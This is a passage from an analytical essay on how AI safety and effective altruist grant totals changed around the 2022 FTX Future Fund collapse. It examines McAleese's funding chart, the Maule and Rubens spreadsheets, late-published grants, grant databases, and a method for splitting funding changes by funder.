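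Open Philanthropy's global health programme could be used to isolate the effect of share prices. It relied on the same donors' fortune as the long-term causes, but Karnofsky expected no immediate change there because of FTX. If the bar for global health grants rose much less, falling share prices could not fully explain why 45% of past giving in the long-term causes no longer qualified. Testing this would require Open Philanthropy to publish the equivalent figure for global health. The comparison would still be imperfect, because in the autumn of 2022 Open Philanthropy also decided to reconsider how it divided money between global health and the long-term causes.

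The funders' private records would be more useful. Open Philanthropy's form for affected grantees asked how much the Future Fund had promised them and how much they had not received. With those answers, its staff could work out which of the resulting grants replaced missing money and which paid for something extra. Its ranked list would also help show how much funding the Future Fund added when it arrived, because a high rank for one of the Fund's projects would suggest that Open Philanthropy might have paid for it anyway. Commenters under Karnofsky's post asked him to publish the list, and the heads of Lightcone and Rethink Priorities were happy for their own rankings to be public. Others worried that readers would treat a judgement on one grant as a verdict on a whole organisation.

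The best test available with public data alone is to compare topics. The Future Fund's list has three grants for learning human values and none that mentions interpretability. If other funders' support for both topics grew at a similar rate after 2022, general growth in the field would be the likelier cause. If support for learning human values grew much faster, and mostly through grants to the Fund's former recipients, the better explanation would be that other funders were replacing the Fund's grants.

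## A chart of yearly AI safety funding and its 2022 bar

Stephen McAleese's bar chart in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* covers AI safety as a whole and does not separate alignment topics. It is still useful for seeing how much the Future Fund can change a trend, because the Fund accounts for more than a quarter of the 2022 bar. McAleese published the chart in July 2023 and updated it in January 2025.

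### What the chart adds up

McAleese added up each year's AI safety grants from the public databases of Open Philanthropy and the other main funders. He defines AI safety as research to reduce risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction, and leaves out work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. He applies this definition loosely, since the SFF grants he counts include support for the Center for the Governance of AI, which works on policy.

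To avoid double counting, McAleese counts Open Philanthropy's gifts to LTFF only in LTFF's total. This probably lowered Open Philanthropy's 2022 total by about $2 million, because LTFF made about $5 million in AI safety grants and Open Philanthropy supplied 40% to 45% of LTFF's funding.

He does not mention a similar correction for SFF, which recommended about $2.1 million for LTFF in 2021 and nothing in 2022. If his SFF total for 2021 includes that money, the chart slightly understates the growth from 2021 to 2022.

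### The $32 million estimate and its August cut-off

The Future Fund's tables show $20 million in AI grants by June 2022. Using the Fund's grant list, McAleese estimated that it gave AI safety projects about $32 million between February and August. He left out grants after 1 August because many donations made after 11 August had to go back to the bankrupt company. He warned that $32 million could be too high if the Fund never paid many of the grants.

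The FTX estate could also reclaim gifts from the spring, so the cut-off does not separate safe grants from risky ones. The cut-off also seems to use the date of each grant, while the clawback rules depend on the date of payment. Three of FTX's six transfers to Lightcone came after 13 August, and some of them could have been instalments of earlier grants. The $32 million may therefore include money that recipients later returned, and it leaves out autumn grants that recipients may have spent and kept.

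A chart of commitments should include the autumn grants, while no cut-off date can show how much money researchers kept.

The estimate is also hard to reproduce. The AI entries in the July copy of the Fund's list total only $12.7 million, so McAleese must have used a longer list, a broader definition or both. An increase in AI funding from $20 million in June to $32 million by August would also have required the Fund to shift sharply towards AI. Its commitments to all causes grew by about $28 million between June and 1 September. An extra $12 million for AI would be 43% of that, but AI had received only 15% of the money up to June.

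Such a shift is possible, since the Center for AI Safety alone received at least $6.5 million from FTX between May and September. But McAleese may also have counted grants that the Fund listed under other headings, such as effective altruism. The gap between $20 million and $32 million could therefore come from different definitions as well as different dates.

### The change from 2022 to 2023

The July 2023 version gives each funder's total for 2022, and McAleese's update gives the totals for 2023. In millions of dollars:

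| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 73 | 46 | −27 |
| SFF | 7 | 30 | +23 |
| LTFF | 5 | 4.3 | −0.7 |
| Future Fund | 32 | 0 | −32 |

Combining the two versions is probably safe. Open Philanthropy's lifetime total for AI safety grew by $29 million from the first to the second, about what its grants from the rest of 2023 would have added, so its 2022 figure is unlikely to have changed much.

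The table below repeats the comparison with three values for the Future Fund:

| Future Fund in 2022 | Total for 2022 | Total for 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $85M | $80.3M | −6% |
| $20M | $105M | $80.3M | −24% |
| $32M | $117M | $80.3M | −31% |

Funding falls in every row, but most of the 31% fall comes from the Future Fund's disappearance. If every other funder had given the same amount in both years, the total would still have fallen by 27%. In July 2023 McAleese projected a fall of about 30% for the year, which *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* cites as one sign that AI safety had become shorter of money. That may well have been true for applicants, but the figure is weak evidence of whether the remaining funders were losing interest.

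Without the Future Fund, the fall is only $4.7 million, less than the $6.9 million that Open Philanthropy granted to the research group Epoch in April 2023. Several reasonable changes to the data would be enough to reverse it. The next table applies them one at a time, always with the Future Fund at zero:

| Change to the data | 2022 | 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $85M | $80.3M | −6% |
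| Add the US National Science Foundation's new programme | $85M | $90.3M | +6% |
| Raise Open Philanthropy's 2023 total to $60M | $85M | $94.3M | +11% |
| Remove two Open Philanthropy grants from November 2022 | $78.6M | $80.3M | +2% |
| Count 80% of SFF's 2022 money as AI safety | $92.6M | $80.3M | −13% |

The National Science Foundation planned to spend $10 million on AI safety research in 2023, so adding it would replace one break in the series with another. The $60 million for Open Philanthropy comes from *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, which projected it from about $36 million in public grants up to July. McAleese's later figure of $46 million is based on a full year of data, but the two counts may differ in how some grants were classified.

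In November, Open Philanthropy gave $1.25 million to ARC, exactly the amount ARC had received from FTX and set aside to return. It also gave $5.16 million that month to the Center for AI Safety, another recipient of FTX money. Neither grant was necessarily a replacement for FTX money, though the matching amounts make it quite likely for ARC. If both were replacements, setting the Future Fund to zero removes FTX's grants but leaves in $6.4 million that Open Philanthropy gave because FTX had failed.

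The SFF figures, by contrast, may understate the fall among continuing funders. McAleese counts about $7 million of SFF's 2022 grants as AI safety, which is 38% of its regular rounds that year. His $30 million for 2023 includes Lightspeed Grants, which planned to give about $5 million. The remaining $25 million is 80% of SFF's regular rounds for 2023. SFF may have moved that far towards AI in one year, or McAleese may have sorted the grants differently. Applying the 80% share to 2022 would more than double the fall among continuing funders.

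If the chart counts the Future Fund at $20 million or $32 million, none of these changes alone would turn the fall into a rise. If it leaves the Fund out, the safest reading is that the three continuing funders' combined giving was roughly flat. It stayed flat in 2024, when McAleese estimates that they gave $80.8 million in total.

His total for 2024 is much higher, at $111.2 million, which is nearly back to the 2022 level. However, $30.4 million of it comes from sources that are missing from his 2022 figures, including the National Science Foundation, OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the Future of Life Institute. These sources make up 27% of the 2024 total, the same share as the Future Fund in 2022. The 2024 total may also include some double counting, because $5 million of the National Science Foundation's $20 million programme came from Open Philanthropy.

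### Other irregular years

A commenter who checked the chart's moving average in 2023 listed the yearly totals behind it:

| Year | Total | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $6.6M | +$5.4M |
| 2017 | $43.2M | +$36.7M |
| 2018 | $4.3M | −$38.9M |
| 2019 | $63.8M | +$59.5M |
| 2020 | $19.6M | −$44.2M |
| 2021 | $90.8M | +$71.1M |
| 2022 | $118.7M | +$28.0M |

The 2022 bar is the tallest, but the change from 2021 to 2022 is the smallest since 2016. Earlier swings came largely from Open Philanthropy's multi-year grants, which appear in full in the year they were made. The funder's $30 million grant to OpenAI makes up more than two-thirds of the 2017 total. The drop in 2018 and the rise in 2019 are therefore poor evidence that funders' interest in AI safety changed.

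Whether funding rose in 2022 can also depend on whether the Future Fund's grants are counted. Without its $32 million, the total falls by 4%, from $90.8 million in 2021 to $86.7 million in 2022. But the 2021 total includes all $11 million of Open Philanthropy's five-year grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Spreading that grant evenly over its five years lowers the 2021 total to $82.0 million and raises the 2022 total to $88.9 million, turning the fall into an 8% rise. Spreading every multi-year grant would be better, but it would require knowing how long each one lasts.

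The commenter's totals cover only the main funders, but McAleese's updated chart has an "Other" category that includes large cryptocurrency gifts of about $15 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and $25 million to the Future of Life Institute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gift was made in 2021. If the Future of Life Institute gift was too, the 2021 total rises to about $131 million, more than the 2022 total even with the Future Fund at its full $32 million.

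The chart still omits the $665 million gift the institute received in 2021, which would make the 2021 bar more than six times as tall as the 2022 bar. Leaving it out is reasonable because the institute is itself a grantmaker. Its grants should count when it makes them, just as Open Philanthropy's gifts to LTFF count when LTFF passes them on. Counted this way, the gift adds only a little each year. In 2025 the institute made eight grants worth $7.08 million, according to Manifund.

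Once a chart includes the crypto gifts and spreads long grants over their terms, the 2022 total no longer looks exceptional. The year is still unusual because part of its total came from the Future Fund, which had collapsed by the end of the year. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, by contrast, could plan on five years of money from one grant. Spreading long grants makes the chart more accurate, but spreading the Future Fund's grants over later years would wrongly count any money it never paid.

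McAleese also smoothed the totals with an exponential moving average, which has this problem. The smoothed value $E_t$ for a year with total $x_t$ is

$$E_t = 0.4x_t + 0.6E_{t-1}$$

A one-off $32 million in 2022 adds $12.8 million to the smoothed line in 2022, $7.7 million in 2023 and $4.6 million in 2024. The smoothed line falls more gently than the bars because it counts part of the Future Fund's 2022 money in later years, when the Fund no longer existed.

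A straight trend line fitted to the totals from 2014 to 2022 rises by about $13.2 million a year, in line with the average increase of $13 million that McAleese reports. Without the Future Fund, it rises by $11.0 million a year. The trend line is therefore sensitive to one donor's grants in the last year, which account for a sixth of the estimated growth over the whole period.

### The much larger totals for 2025 and 2026

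By 2025 the main funders were giving several times as much. Manifund's funder bulletin lists $409 million for that year from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The July 2026 version listed $400 million from 226 grants, while the November version lists 232 grants. The November table adds up to about $566 million for 2025, not counting two funders with no figure for that year, and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

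The 2026 total is a forecast, and parts of it have changed a lot. In July the bulletin's estimate for Longview Philanthropy was $350 million, based on doubling the growth in Longview's running total over the first half of the year. By November the estimate had fallen to $200 million. The $150 million drop is almost five times the Future Fund's $32 million.

The bulletin also warns that some money may appear under two funders. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and expects to make $11 million in grants in 2026, and the bulletin counts both organisations' giving. McAleese removed the equivalent overlap between Open Philanthropy and LTFF. Manifund expects the overlaps to have little effect on the overall picture, which is reasonable at this scale.

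### Why the two sets of totals do not join

Putting McAleese's $111.2 million for 2024 next to the bulletin's $566 million for 2025 would suggest that funding grew fivefold in a year. Much of that jump comes from changing sources. The funders' own figures show how much, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2024, McAleese | 2025, Manifund | 2024, funder's own | 2025, funder's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
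| Coefficient Giving | 63.6 | 409 | 168 | 351 |
| SFF | 13.2 | 35 | 41 | 35 |

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports its commitments for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which includes training and support for new researchers. Those commitments roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025. Someone who took the earlier figure from McAleese and the later one from Manifund would conclude that Coefficient Giving's funding grew more than sixfold.

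For SFF, the joined figures get even the direction of change wrong, nearly tripling while the annual totals on SFF's website fall by 15%. McAleese counts only AI safety grants, and even his total for all of SFF's 2024 grants, $19.86 million, is less than half of the $41 million on SFF's website. The website probably includes money that SFF distributed outside the rounds he counted. Manifund uses SFF's full 2025 total, including the roughly 15% that went to causes other than AI safety.

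The Coefficient Giving figures differ partly because Manifund counts two Coefficient Giving funds in full, and one of them, the GCR Opportunities Fund, covers global catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient Giving's own total also includes commitments that may not yet be in its public database. Its $351 million for technical work, security and fieldbuilding is more than the $324.3 million that the database shows for its entire AI fund.

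It is possible to link the series without treating the totals as equivalent. If the grants McAleese counts grew at the same rate as Coefficient Giving's wider total, his $63.6 million for 2024 would become

$$63.6 \times \frac{351}{168} \approx 133$$

million dollars in 2025, about a third of Manifund's figure. The assumption could easily be wrong, since fieldbuilding and security may have grown faster than alignment research. It is still a better estimate of like-for-like growth than a line from $63.6 million to $409 million.

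A single database with one set of rules might eventually avoid the problem. *Announcing Trace* describes a database that tracks $2.8 billion in AI safety funding since 2003 from more than 700 funders, drawing partly on the Future Fund's archived website. The database also includes rough estimates for funders that don't publish their grants. Manifund (2026) warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some may be wrong. Anyone using the database for a yearly series would need to check the labels on the largest grants and separate the estimates from the published figures.

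The Future Fund's AI total of $32 million is about 6% of the bulletin's 2025 total and less than 2% of the total expected for 2026. On a chart where the 2026 bar is 10 centimetres tall, the Future Fund's money would be under 2 millimetres high. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, about 11 times the Future Fund's AI total.

The Fund can still distort long-term growth rates when 2022 is the starting year. Including it raises the 2022 total from $85 million to $117 million, which makes the growth multiple from 2022 to any later year 27% smaller.

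## Two counts of effective altruist grants, from 2022 and 2025

Effective altruist donors support global health, animal welfare and work to reduce long-term risks, including risks from AI. Two public spreadsheets add up their grants by cause. Tyler Maule made the first in August 2022, while the Future Fund was still making grants, and Jacco Rubens made the second in November 2025. Both cover far more than McAleese's chart of AI safety grants. People used FTX to explain differences in both sets of figures, but those differences came partly from how the data was compiled.

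### Maule's estimate for 2022

In *Historical EA funding data*, Maule (2022) counted $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, about 63% of it for global health. He counted $139.5 million for long-term causes to that point in 2022 and projected about $200 million for the full year.

The $139.5 million consisted of $97 million from the Future Fund and $42.5 million from Open Philanthropy. The $97 million matches the sum of every row in the Fund's June table except effective altruism, which Maule counted as infrastructure, so his long-term total includes the Fund's grants for economic growth and its "other" row. Fortune (2022) mentions a $7.5 million pledge to Our World in Data, which publishes figures on poverty, disease and war. If the June table included that pledge, so did the long-term total, although another analyst could reasonably put it under global health.

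Maule couldn't simply multiply the first eight months by 12/8, because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants late. He judged that its database was complete to about June, and found that 49% of its money in earlier years was dated January to June. Dividing $42.5 million by 0.49 gives about $87 million. For the Future Fund he seems to have added the $25 million that the Fund had said it was likely to grant soon, which would have raised its June total of $132 million to $157 million. Scaling the long-term part in the same way gives the projection, in millions of dollars:

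$$\frac{42.5}{0.49} + 97 \times \frac{157}{132} \approx 87 + 115 = 202$$

Multiplying the $35 million that Maule recorded for the Fund's infrastructure grants by the same factor, 157/132, gives $41.6 million, which is his estimate for the year.

This was a cautious estimate for the Fund, since it left almost nothing for grants in the autumn. The Fund had already committed $160 million by 1 September. If 73% of that was for long-term causes, as in June, the long-term part was about $118 million. NunoSempere (2022) guessed a share between 50% and 80% in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*. Open Philanthropy eventually listed about $72 million in AI grants for 2022, and Maule's August data already included $17 million of its other long-term grants. The three figures add up to $207 million, so the two funders probably committed the $200 million that Maule expected.

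Because of the collapse, funders did not deliver all the money they promised in 2022, and nobody knows how much of the Fund's unpaid and returned money was for long-term causes. Maule's projection is therefore a fair estimate of what funders promised that year but too high for what recipients kept.

### The grant hidden under "Longtermism"

One commenter broke down the $139.5 million and concluded that the Future Fund had given ten times as much to AI as Open Philanthropy. The Fund had given $20 million through 76 grants, while Open Philanthropy had given $1.8 million in a single grant for a fellowship that supported 11 machine learning researchers over five years. The commenter thought the Fund took this approach because it made decisions quickly and wanted to learn from many different grants.

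Maule replied that the comparison was wrong because of how Open Philanthropy labeled its grants. The funder treated "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" as a category within "Longtermism", the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. A grant could have both labels on the website, but the downloadable file included only one. Maule pointed to a grant of over $13 million from March 2022 that was listed in the file only under "Longtermism".

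That grant must be the $13,277,348 that Open Philanthropy recommended for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), its only AI grant of that size dated March 2022. Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2022)* describes it as four years of support for Neil Thompson's research on modelling the trends and impacts of AI and computing. Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Open Philanthropy has its own page for the same grant, so combining the two funders' lists would count the $13.3 million twice.

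Adding the MIT grant removes most of the gap. Adding the grants that Open Philanthropy had made but not yet published reverses it:

| Open Philanthropy's AI grants, January to June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Future Fund, to June | Future Fund divided by Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as AI in the August download | $1.8M | $20M | 10.9 |
| With the MIT grant added | $15.1M | $20M | 1.3 |
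| All those it later published | $42.4M | $20M | 0.5 |

The last row is the best comparison of the two funders' commitments, and McAleese's figures give a similar ratio between them for the year. The row covers 21 Open Philanthropy grants, one of which had the download's AI label.

The error did not change Maule's long-term total, because both labels fall under long-term causes. It affects only the smaller categories within that total, which anyone studying alignment has to use. Even the correct label, AI, would not be enough to identify alignment funding. The MIT grant belongs under AI, but it is for research on trends in computing, which is not alignment research under the rule used above to sort the Future Fund's grants.

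### Late and unpublished grants

The table also gives a rough measure of how much Open Philanthropy had yet to publish as of August. Maule's data included about $28 million of Open Philanthropy's long-term grants outside biosecurity, including $3 million for short videos by the YouTube channel Kurzgesagt. At most $25 million was therefore for AI, but Open Philanthropy eventually dated $42.4 million of AI grants to the first half of the year. Unless Maule counted some AI grants under another cause or the funder later changed their dates, at least $17 million was missing, which is more than the amount hidden by the label.

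One particularly important omission for alignment was the $14,459,002 that Open Philanthropy granted in April 2022 for alignment projects working with deep learning systems, the large neural networks behind most modern AI. Maule's figures have less than $10 million left after the MIT grant, the fellowship and the videos, so they can't include this grant. It was larger than the Future Fund's 12 sorted alignment grants combined, which total $9.3 million. Someone comparing alignment funding in August 2022 would have seen the Future Fund's grants but not the largest one from its main counterpart.

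Even after publication, the grant was hard to classify because the database has one entry for several projects and names no recipient. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* confirms that some entries group similar grants. It says that entries usually appear within a few months, though staff sometimes wait for the recipient to make its own announcement. In rare cases the funder never publishes a grant, because publication could endanger the recipient or make its work much less effective, for example in a sensitive political setting.

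A delay of a few months in recording grants is enough to make the latest year look weak. On 20 November 2022, nine days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, NunoSempere charted Open Philanthropy's giving by year, and a reader, Abby Hoskin, asked why 2022 was so much lower than 2021. NunoSempere replied that the data included whatever was in the database a few days earlier, probably most of November's grants. Given the usual delay, that estimate was probably too high. Berger's later totals show that Open Philanthropy's giving rose in 2022, so the chart wrongly showed a fall. Readers could easily have mistaken that fall for a sign of the crisis so soon after the bankruptcy.

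Delays in recording grants also move them between years. Maule thought his global health total for 2021, about $400 million, was too low because GiveWell had reported directing more than $500 million. GiveWell's reporting year ran to the end of January 2022, and Open Philanthropy dated $26 million of global health grants to that month. Maule suspected that Open Philanthropy had also promised some money in 2021 and recorded it months later.

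Grants published late also weakened one of Maule's explanations, which had fit the data available at the time. Another commenter asked him why donors had become so interested in effective altruism's own infrastructure in 2022. He answered that FTX's arrival was the biggest factor, since it had given more that year than all other donors combined in the previous two. The Fund had given $34 million, compared with $30.4 million from other donors in 2020 and 2021. But Open Philanthropy eventually listed about $72 million for growing the effective altruism community in 2022, of which $31 million was dated January to June. The Fund's arrival still accounts for a large part of the increase, but Open Philanthropy, an established funder, gave about twice as much.

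### The 2025 count and its reported decline

Rubens (2025) couldn't find a summary of effective altruist funding more recent than Maule's, so he made one from the grant databases of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, SFF and Effective Altruism Funds, and summary figures from Animal Charity Evaluators. His *Historical EA funding data: 2025 update* first concluded that grantmaking had declined steadily "since 2022 / FTX".

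One commenter thought that global health explained the whole decline and that other causes were stable or growing. Another replied with the changes from 2022 to 2024, in the first column below. Rubens had converted all amounts to 2025 dollars, and US consumer prices rose by about 7.2% between those two years. If the commenter used his converted figures, as seems likely, the changes before inflation are those in the second column:

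| Cause | Change after inflation | Approximate change before inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | −9% | −2% |
| Long-term causes | −13% | −7% |
| Animal welfare | −23% | −17% |
| Infrastructure | −21% | −15% |
| Other | +23% | +32% |

Inflation accounts for about half of the fall in funding for long-term causes and most of the fall for global health. Adjusting for inflation is the right way to measure how much research the money could buy. But a funder that gave the same number of dollars in both years would then show a fall of nearly 7%, which would not be evidence that it had lost interest.

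The two commenters were partly talking about different things. Global health had the smallest percentage fall but, as the first commenter's side pointed out, the largest fall in dollars, because it receives much more money than the other causes. The 13% fall is the relevant one for alignment, and how to interpret it depends on whether the 2022 figure includes the Future Fund.

The Fund is not among the sources Rubens lists. As an illustration that ignores inflation, suppose the listed funders gave an invented $120 million to long-term causes in 2022. If the 2022 total excludes the Fund's $97 million, a 13% fall means that these funders gave $104 million in 2024. If it includes the Fund's money, the total would have fallen from $217 million to $189 million. In that case, since the Fund gave nothing in 2024, the other funders must have increased their giving by 57%. The published 13% fall could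 therefore mean that the remaining funders gave somewhat less or much more.

McAleese's roughly flat totals for the three continuing AI safety funders fit the retreat better, which suggests that the Fund's money was left out. But AI safety is only part of the long-term total, and there is some evidence on the other side. Rubens was updating Maule's count, which did include the Fund, and he listed several reasons why his numbers differed from Maule's:

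- He adjusted for inflation.
- He used GiveWell's grant database, where Maule had used its annual reports.
- He removed double counting in a different way.
- He kept "other" causes, such as criminal justice reform, which Maule had excluded and which had received about 20% of Open Philanthropy's money.

Dropping more than $130 million from 2022 would have been an obvious reason to add. Anyone who wants to use his 2022 figure should first check whether the entries behind it include the Future Fund. If they don't, the loss of its grants can't explain any of the recorded decline, although the collapse could still have contributed by leading other funders to raise their standards.

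### Why Rubens withdrew the conclusion

The most recent part of the decline was based on incomplete data for 2025. Rubens estimated the full year by judging how far into it each database was complete and scaling up. GiveWell's looked complete to the end of June, so he doubled its total for the first half of the year. He found the resulting drop suspicious and wondered whether GiveWell was holding money back while cuts to US foreign aid disrupted its field.

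A commenter pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant $350 million in 2025, $155 million more than Rubens had estimated. The final total was probably higher. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) shows that $303 million was 71% of the funds GiveWell directed that year, which implies a total of about $427 million. Rubens's original estimate of $195 million was less than half of that, though "funds directed" may cover more than the grants in the database.

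Open Philanthropy's 2025 figure had a similar problem. Another comment suggested that its database could be missing as much as half of that year's spending on global catastrophic risks, the category that includes AI safety. If a funder gives $200 million in each of two years but has published only $100 million of the second year's grants, the chart shows a 50% fall.

Rubens then revised the post. He raised Open Philanthropy's totals for 2024 and 2025 to reflect grants it had not yet published or never would, and replaced his GiveWell estimate with GiveWell's own. He also added two funders, Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge, which encourages entrepreneurs to give. He wrote that he no longer endorsed some of his observations and that the new data contradicted the idea of an overall decline.

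Rubens was right to withdraw the claim, because the fall was artificial, but the revised chart can't establish that funding grew after 2022 either. Most of the added money is in the last two years, so those bars now include funders and unpublished grants that the earlier ones lack, and the rise may be artificial too. He warned that those two years were much less comparable with earlier ones.

He also cited a 2025 memo in which Luke Moore and Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can found that effective giving grew to about $1.2 billion in 2024, with much of the growth coming from Founders Pledge and the Navigation Fund. As a commenter noted, they compared 2024 only with 2023. Their result is good evidence that funding did not decline in 2024, but it could still have been below its 2022 level.

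When asked for more detail on the long-term category, Rubens found that AI had more money than in the previous five years or so, while other long-term causes had about the same. This surprised a commenter who knew of several organisations working on global catastrophic risks that had shrunk or closed. Rubens explained that he had used only Open Philanthropy's grants and its own categories for this breakdown, so an organisation's loss of money from SFF would not have affected the result.

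FTX was a tempting explanation in both counts because it was well known and the timing fit. In 2022, most of the Future Fund's apparent lead over Open Philanthropy in AI giving disappeared once Maule restored a label, and the rest disappeared once Open Philanthropy published its grants, although the commenter had offered a plausible explanation for that lead. In 2025, unpublished grants and missing funders produced part of the decline that seemed to begin with the collapse. The collapse did affect other funders, including Open Philanthropy and LTFF, which raised their standards. Those effects are worth estimating only after checking that the amounts being compared cover the same funders and equally complete years.

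One commenter on the 2025 count suggested adding up what each charity received from all its funders. This would include funders outside effective altruism, who may supply most of the money. Someone who had looked into the idea replied that the data were much harder to get than expected. Charities' accounts could also show which of the Future Fund's promised grants were paid.

### The Future Fund in later databases

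Whether a chart has a spike in 2022 can depend on which database its author used. In *OpenBook*, Weinberg and Austin (2023) announced a website listing about 4,000 grants and named the Future Fund as one of the donors. They took most of their data from an earlier site by Vipul Naik and Issa Rice, added recent grants from three other funders, and removed some donations by the Gates Foundation and Vitalik Buterin that dominated the totals but had little to do with effective altruism.

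They launched it in January 2023, two months after the bankruptcy. They wrote that donors could use it to see how much money organisations had already received. This was risky for the Future Fund's entries, because some of those organisations were still waiting for grants that were never paid. The announcement doesn't mention marking unpaid or returned grants. It drew complaints about wrong cause labels, which Weinberg traced to a display error and fixed, and about duplicate names such as "Centre for Effective Altruism" and "Center for Effective Altruism". Maule recommended replacing the funders' labels with a few broad categories that add up to 100%, which would have prevented the mistake over the MIT grant.

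*EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) announces a site designed to be easy to maintain. It uses only data that funders were likely to keep updating, and a script refreshes it in seconds. The announcement doesn't name the Future Fund, and the Fund's list, which Smith could find only in archived copies, is unlikely to be updated. A chart made from Foerster's sources would therefore probably show no surge from FTX in 2022 and no fall afterwards. Such a chart would be better for following continuing funders, but it would understate what researchers were offered in 2022.

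The site's first users also found a gap in the most recent data. In February 2026, the site listed no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although the funder's own pages listed newer ones. Foerster fixed this within hours. If nobody had noticed, the largest funder would have appeared to have stopped giving for five months.

The Trace database includes the Future Fund's archived list, which Manifund says it last updated on 24 August 2026. That must be the date of the import, since the Fund's list had not changed for almost four years. The date does not show which grants the Fund paid. Trace also draws on Naik's site, and Manifund repeats his warning that those data are preliminary and not fully checked. If both sources contain the Future Fund's grants, an analyst should check for duplicates before calculating a total for 2022.

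## How to compare alignment topics before and after 2022

The published comparisons across 2022 that went wrong all used totals that covered different things, but for different reasons. In McAleese's chart of AI safety grants, most of the 31% fall after 2022 came from the Future Fund's exit. In Rubens's count of effective altruist grants, part of the decline he reported and later withdrew appeared because funders hadn't yet published some grants. For SFF, joining figures from two sources made a 15% fall look like a near-tripling. Deleting the Future Fund's rows would largely fix McAleese's comparison but wouldn't help with SFF's. It is best to work out why a topic's total changed before treating the change as a sign of interest.

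### Splitting a change into its parts

Splitting a change among continuing, new and departed funders is only a first step, because replacement and reporting also need separating. For topic $k$, the change in the recorded total $R$ from year $t-1$ to year $t$ has five parts:

$$R_{k,t} - R_{k,t-1} = I + P + E - X + M$$

- $I$ is the change at continuing funders that has nothing to do with other funders arriving or leaving.
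- $P$ is replacement, the money continuing funders give to projects that have lost another funder.
- $E$ is entry, the money from funders with no grants on record the year before.
- $X$ is exit, the previous year's money from funders that have since left.
- $M$ is the change caused by reporting, such as new labels or late publication.

Charities use a similar breakdown for their own donors. In an example from Advancing Philanthropy's *A Better Measure of Success* (2011), a charity's donations rose by only $91,000. It gained $594,000 from donors who were new, had returned or gave more, but lost $503,000 from donors who gave less or stopped.

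Anyone with a grant database can calculate entry and exit. The other three parts are mixed together in the continuing funders' figures, where reporting changes are especially easy to miss because the funder stays in the data. Candid and Human Rights Funders Network's *Advancing Human Rights* (2022), a yearly study of foundation grants, reports that the Ford Foundation's human rights giving rose 60% in 2019, partly because Ford kept better records of its grants. The NoVo Foundation's giving fell by half, partly because the researchers had to take its 2019 grants from tax forms, which contain less detail.

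Narrower definitions can also make funding for a topic appear to fall. Human Rights Funders Network and Candid's *Advancing Human Rights* (2020) reports that funding for people with disabilities fell 6% and funding for LGBTQI people fell 2%, and attributes both falls to narrower criteria for those categories. Tightening the definition of interpretability between two years would produce a similar fall.

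Even $I$ is only a rough measure of interest, because it also depends on how share prices affect a funder's assets and on how many grantmakers the funder employs.

### An invented example with two topics

Suppose that continuing funders give topics A and B the same amounts every year, and that a one-year funder appears in 2022 and strongly prefers A. All the figures are invented and in millions of dollars:

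| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Change, 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, continuing funders | 8 | 10 | 12 | +20% |
| A, one-year funder | 0 | 6 | 0 | |
| A, total | 8 | 16 | 12 | −25% |
| B, continuing funders | 8 | 10 | 12 | +20% |
| B, one-year funder | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| B, total | 8 | 11 | 12 | +9% |

The continuing funders treated topics A and B identically. Total funding fell for A and rose for B, and the whole difference between these trends comes from the one-year funder's preference for A.

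Now suppose that $3 million of A's $12 million in 2023 went to projects that the one-year funder had been supporting. The continuing funders' other grants for A then fell from $10 million to $9 million. In the terms above, $I$ is −1, $P$ is 3 and $X$ is 6, which gives the recorded change of −4. The continuing funders' total for A still grew by 20%, although their other grants fell by 10%.

Funders rescue projects they think are worth keeping, so the $3 million is evidence of some interest in A, but not of new interest, because the projects already existed and wouldn't have needed rescue if the one-year funder had survived.

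### Choosing which funders and years to compare

The most useful single correction is to compare only funders that gave in both periods. Candid and Human Rights Funders Network do this every year for human rights grants and call the result a "matched subset". For 2018 and 2019, the subset contained 533 funders, whose giving rose 15%, compared with 10% in the full data. These funders supplied 93% of the 2019 money, so the subset is a good guide to human rights funding.

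A comparison of alignment topics limited to funders with figures for both 2022 and 2023 would include only three of the funders in McAleese's chart, and Open Philanthropy supplied $73 million of their $85 million in 2022. The results would therefore mostly reflect Open Philanthropy's decisions. The comparison would also leave out every funder that started in 2023, so it could help show whether established funders changed their minds, but not how much money researchers could get.

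Comparing 2021 with 2023 is simpler because it doesn't require working out which of the Future Fund's grants were paid. In the invented example, both topics grow by 50%, which is correct if no other funders replaced the lost grants. Replacement would still distort the comparison, since topic A would have grown by only 12.5% without the rescued projects.

Using 2021 as a baseline causes more trouble. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts all of Open Philanthropy's five-year, $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in that year. Compared with spreading the grant evenly, this makes a topic's total $8.8 million higher in 2021 and $2.2 million lower in each of the next four years, which hides $11 million of growth. For a topic like learning human values, the dating of this grant affects the comparison much more than the Future Fund's three grants, which totaled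 $1.2 million.

Averaging several years on each side of 2022 reduces the effect of any single large grant. OpenGlobalRights' *Mapping trends to understand shifts in human rights funding* argues for using five years of data, because a change in one year can have so many causes. The drawback for alignment is that an average running to 2025 includes the field's recent rapid growth, most of which came long after the collapse.

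### Adjusting the amounts

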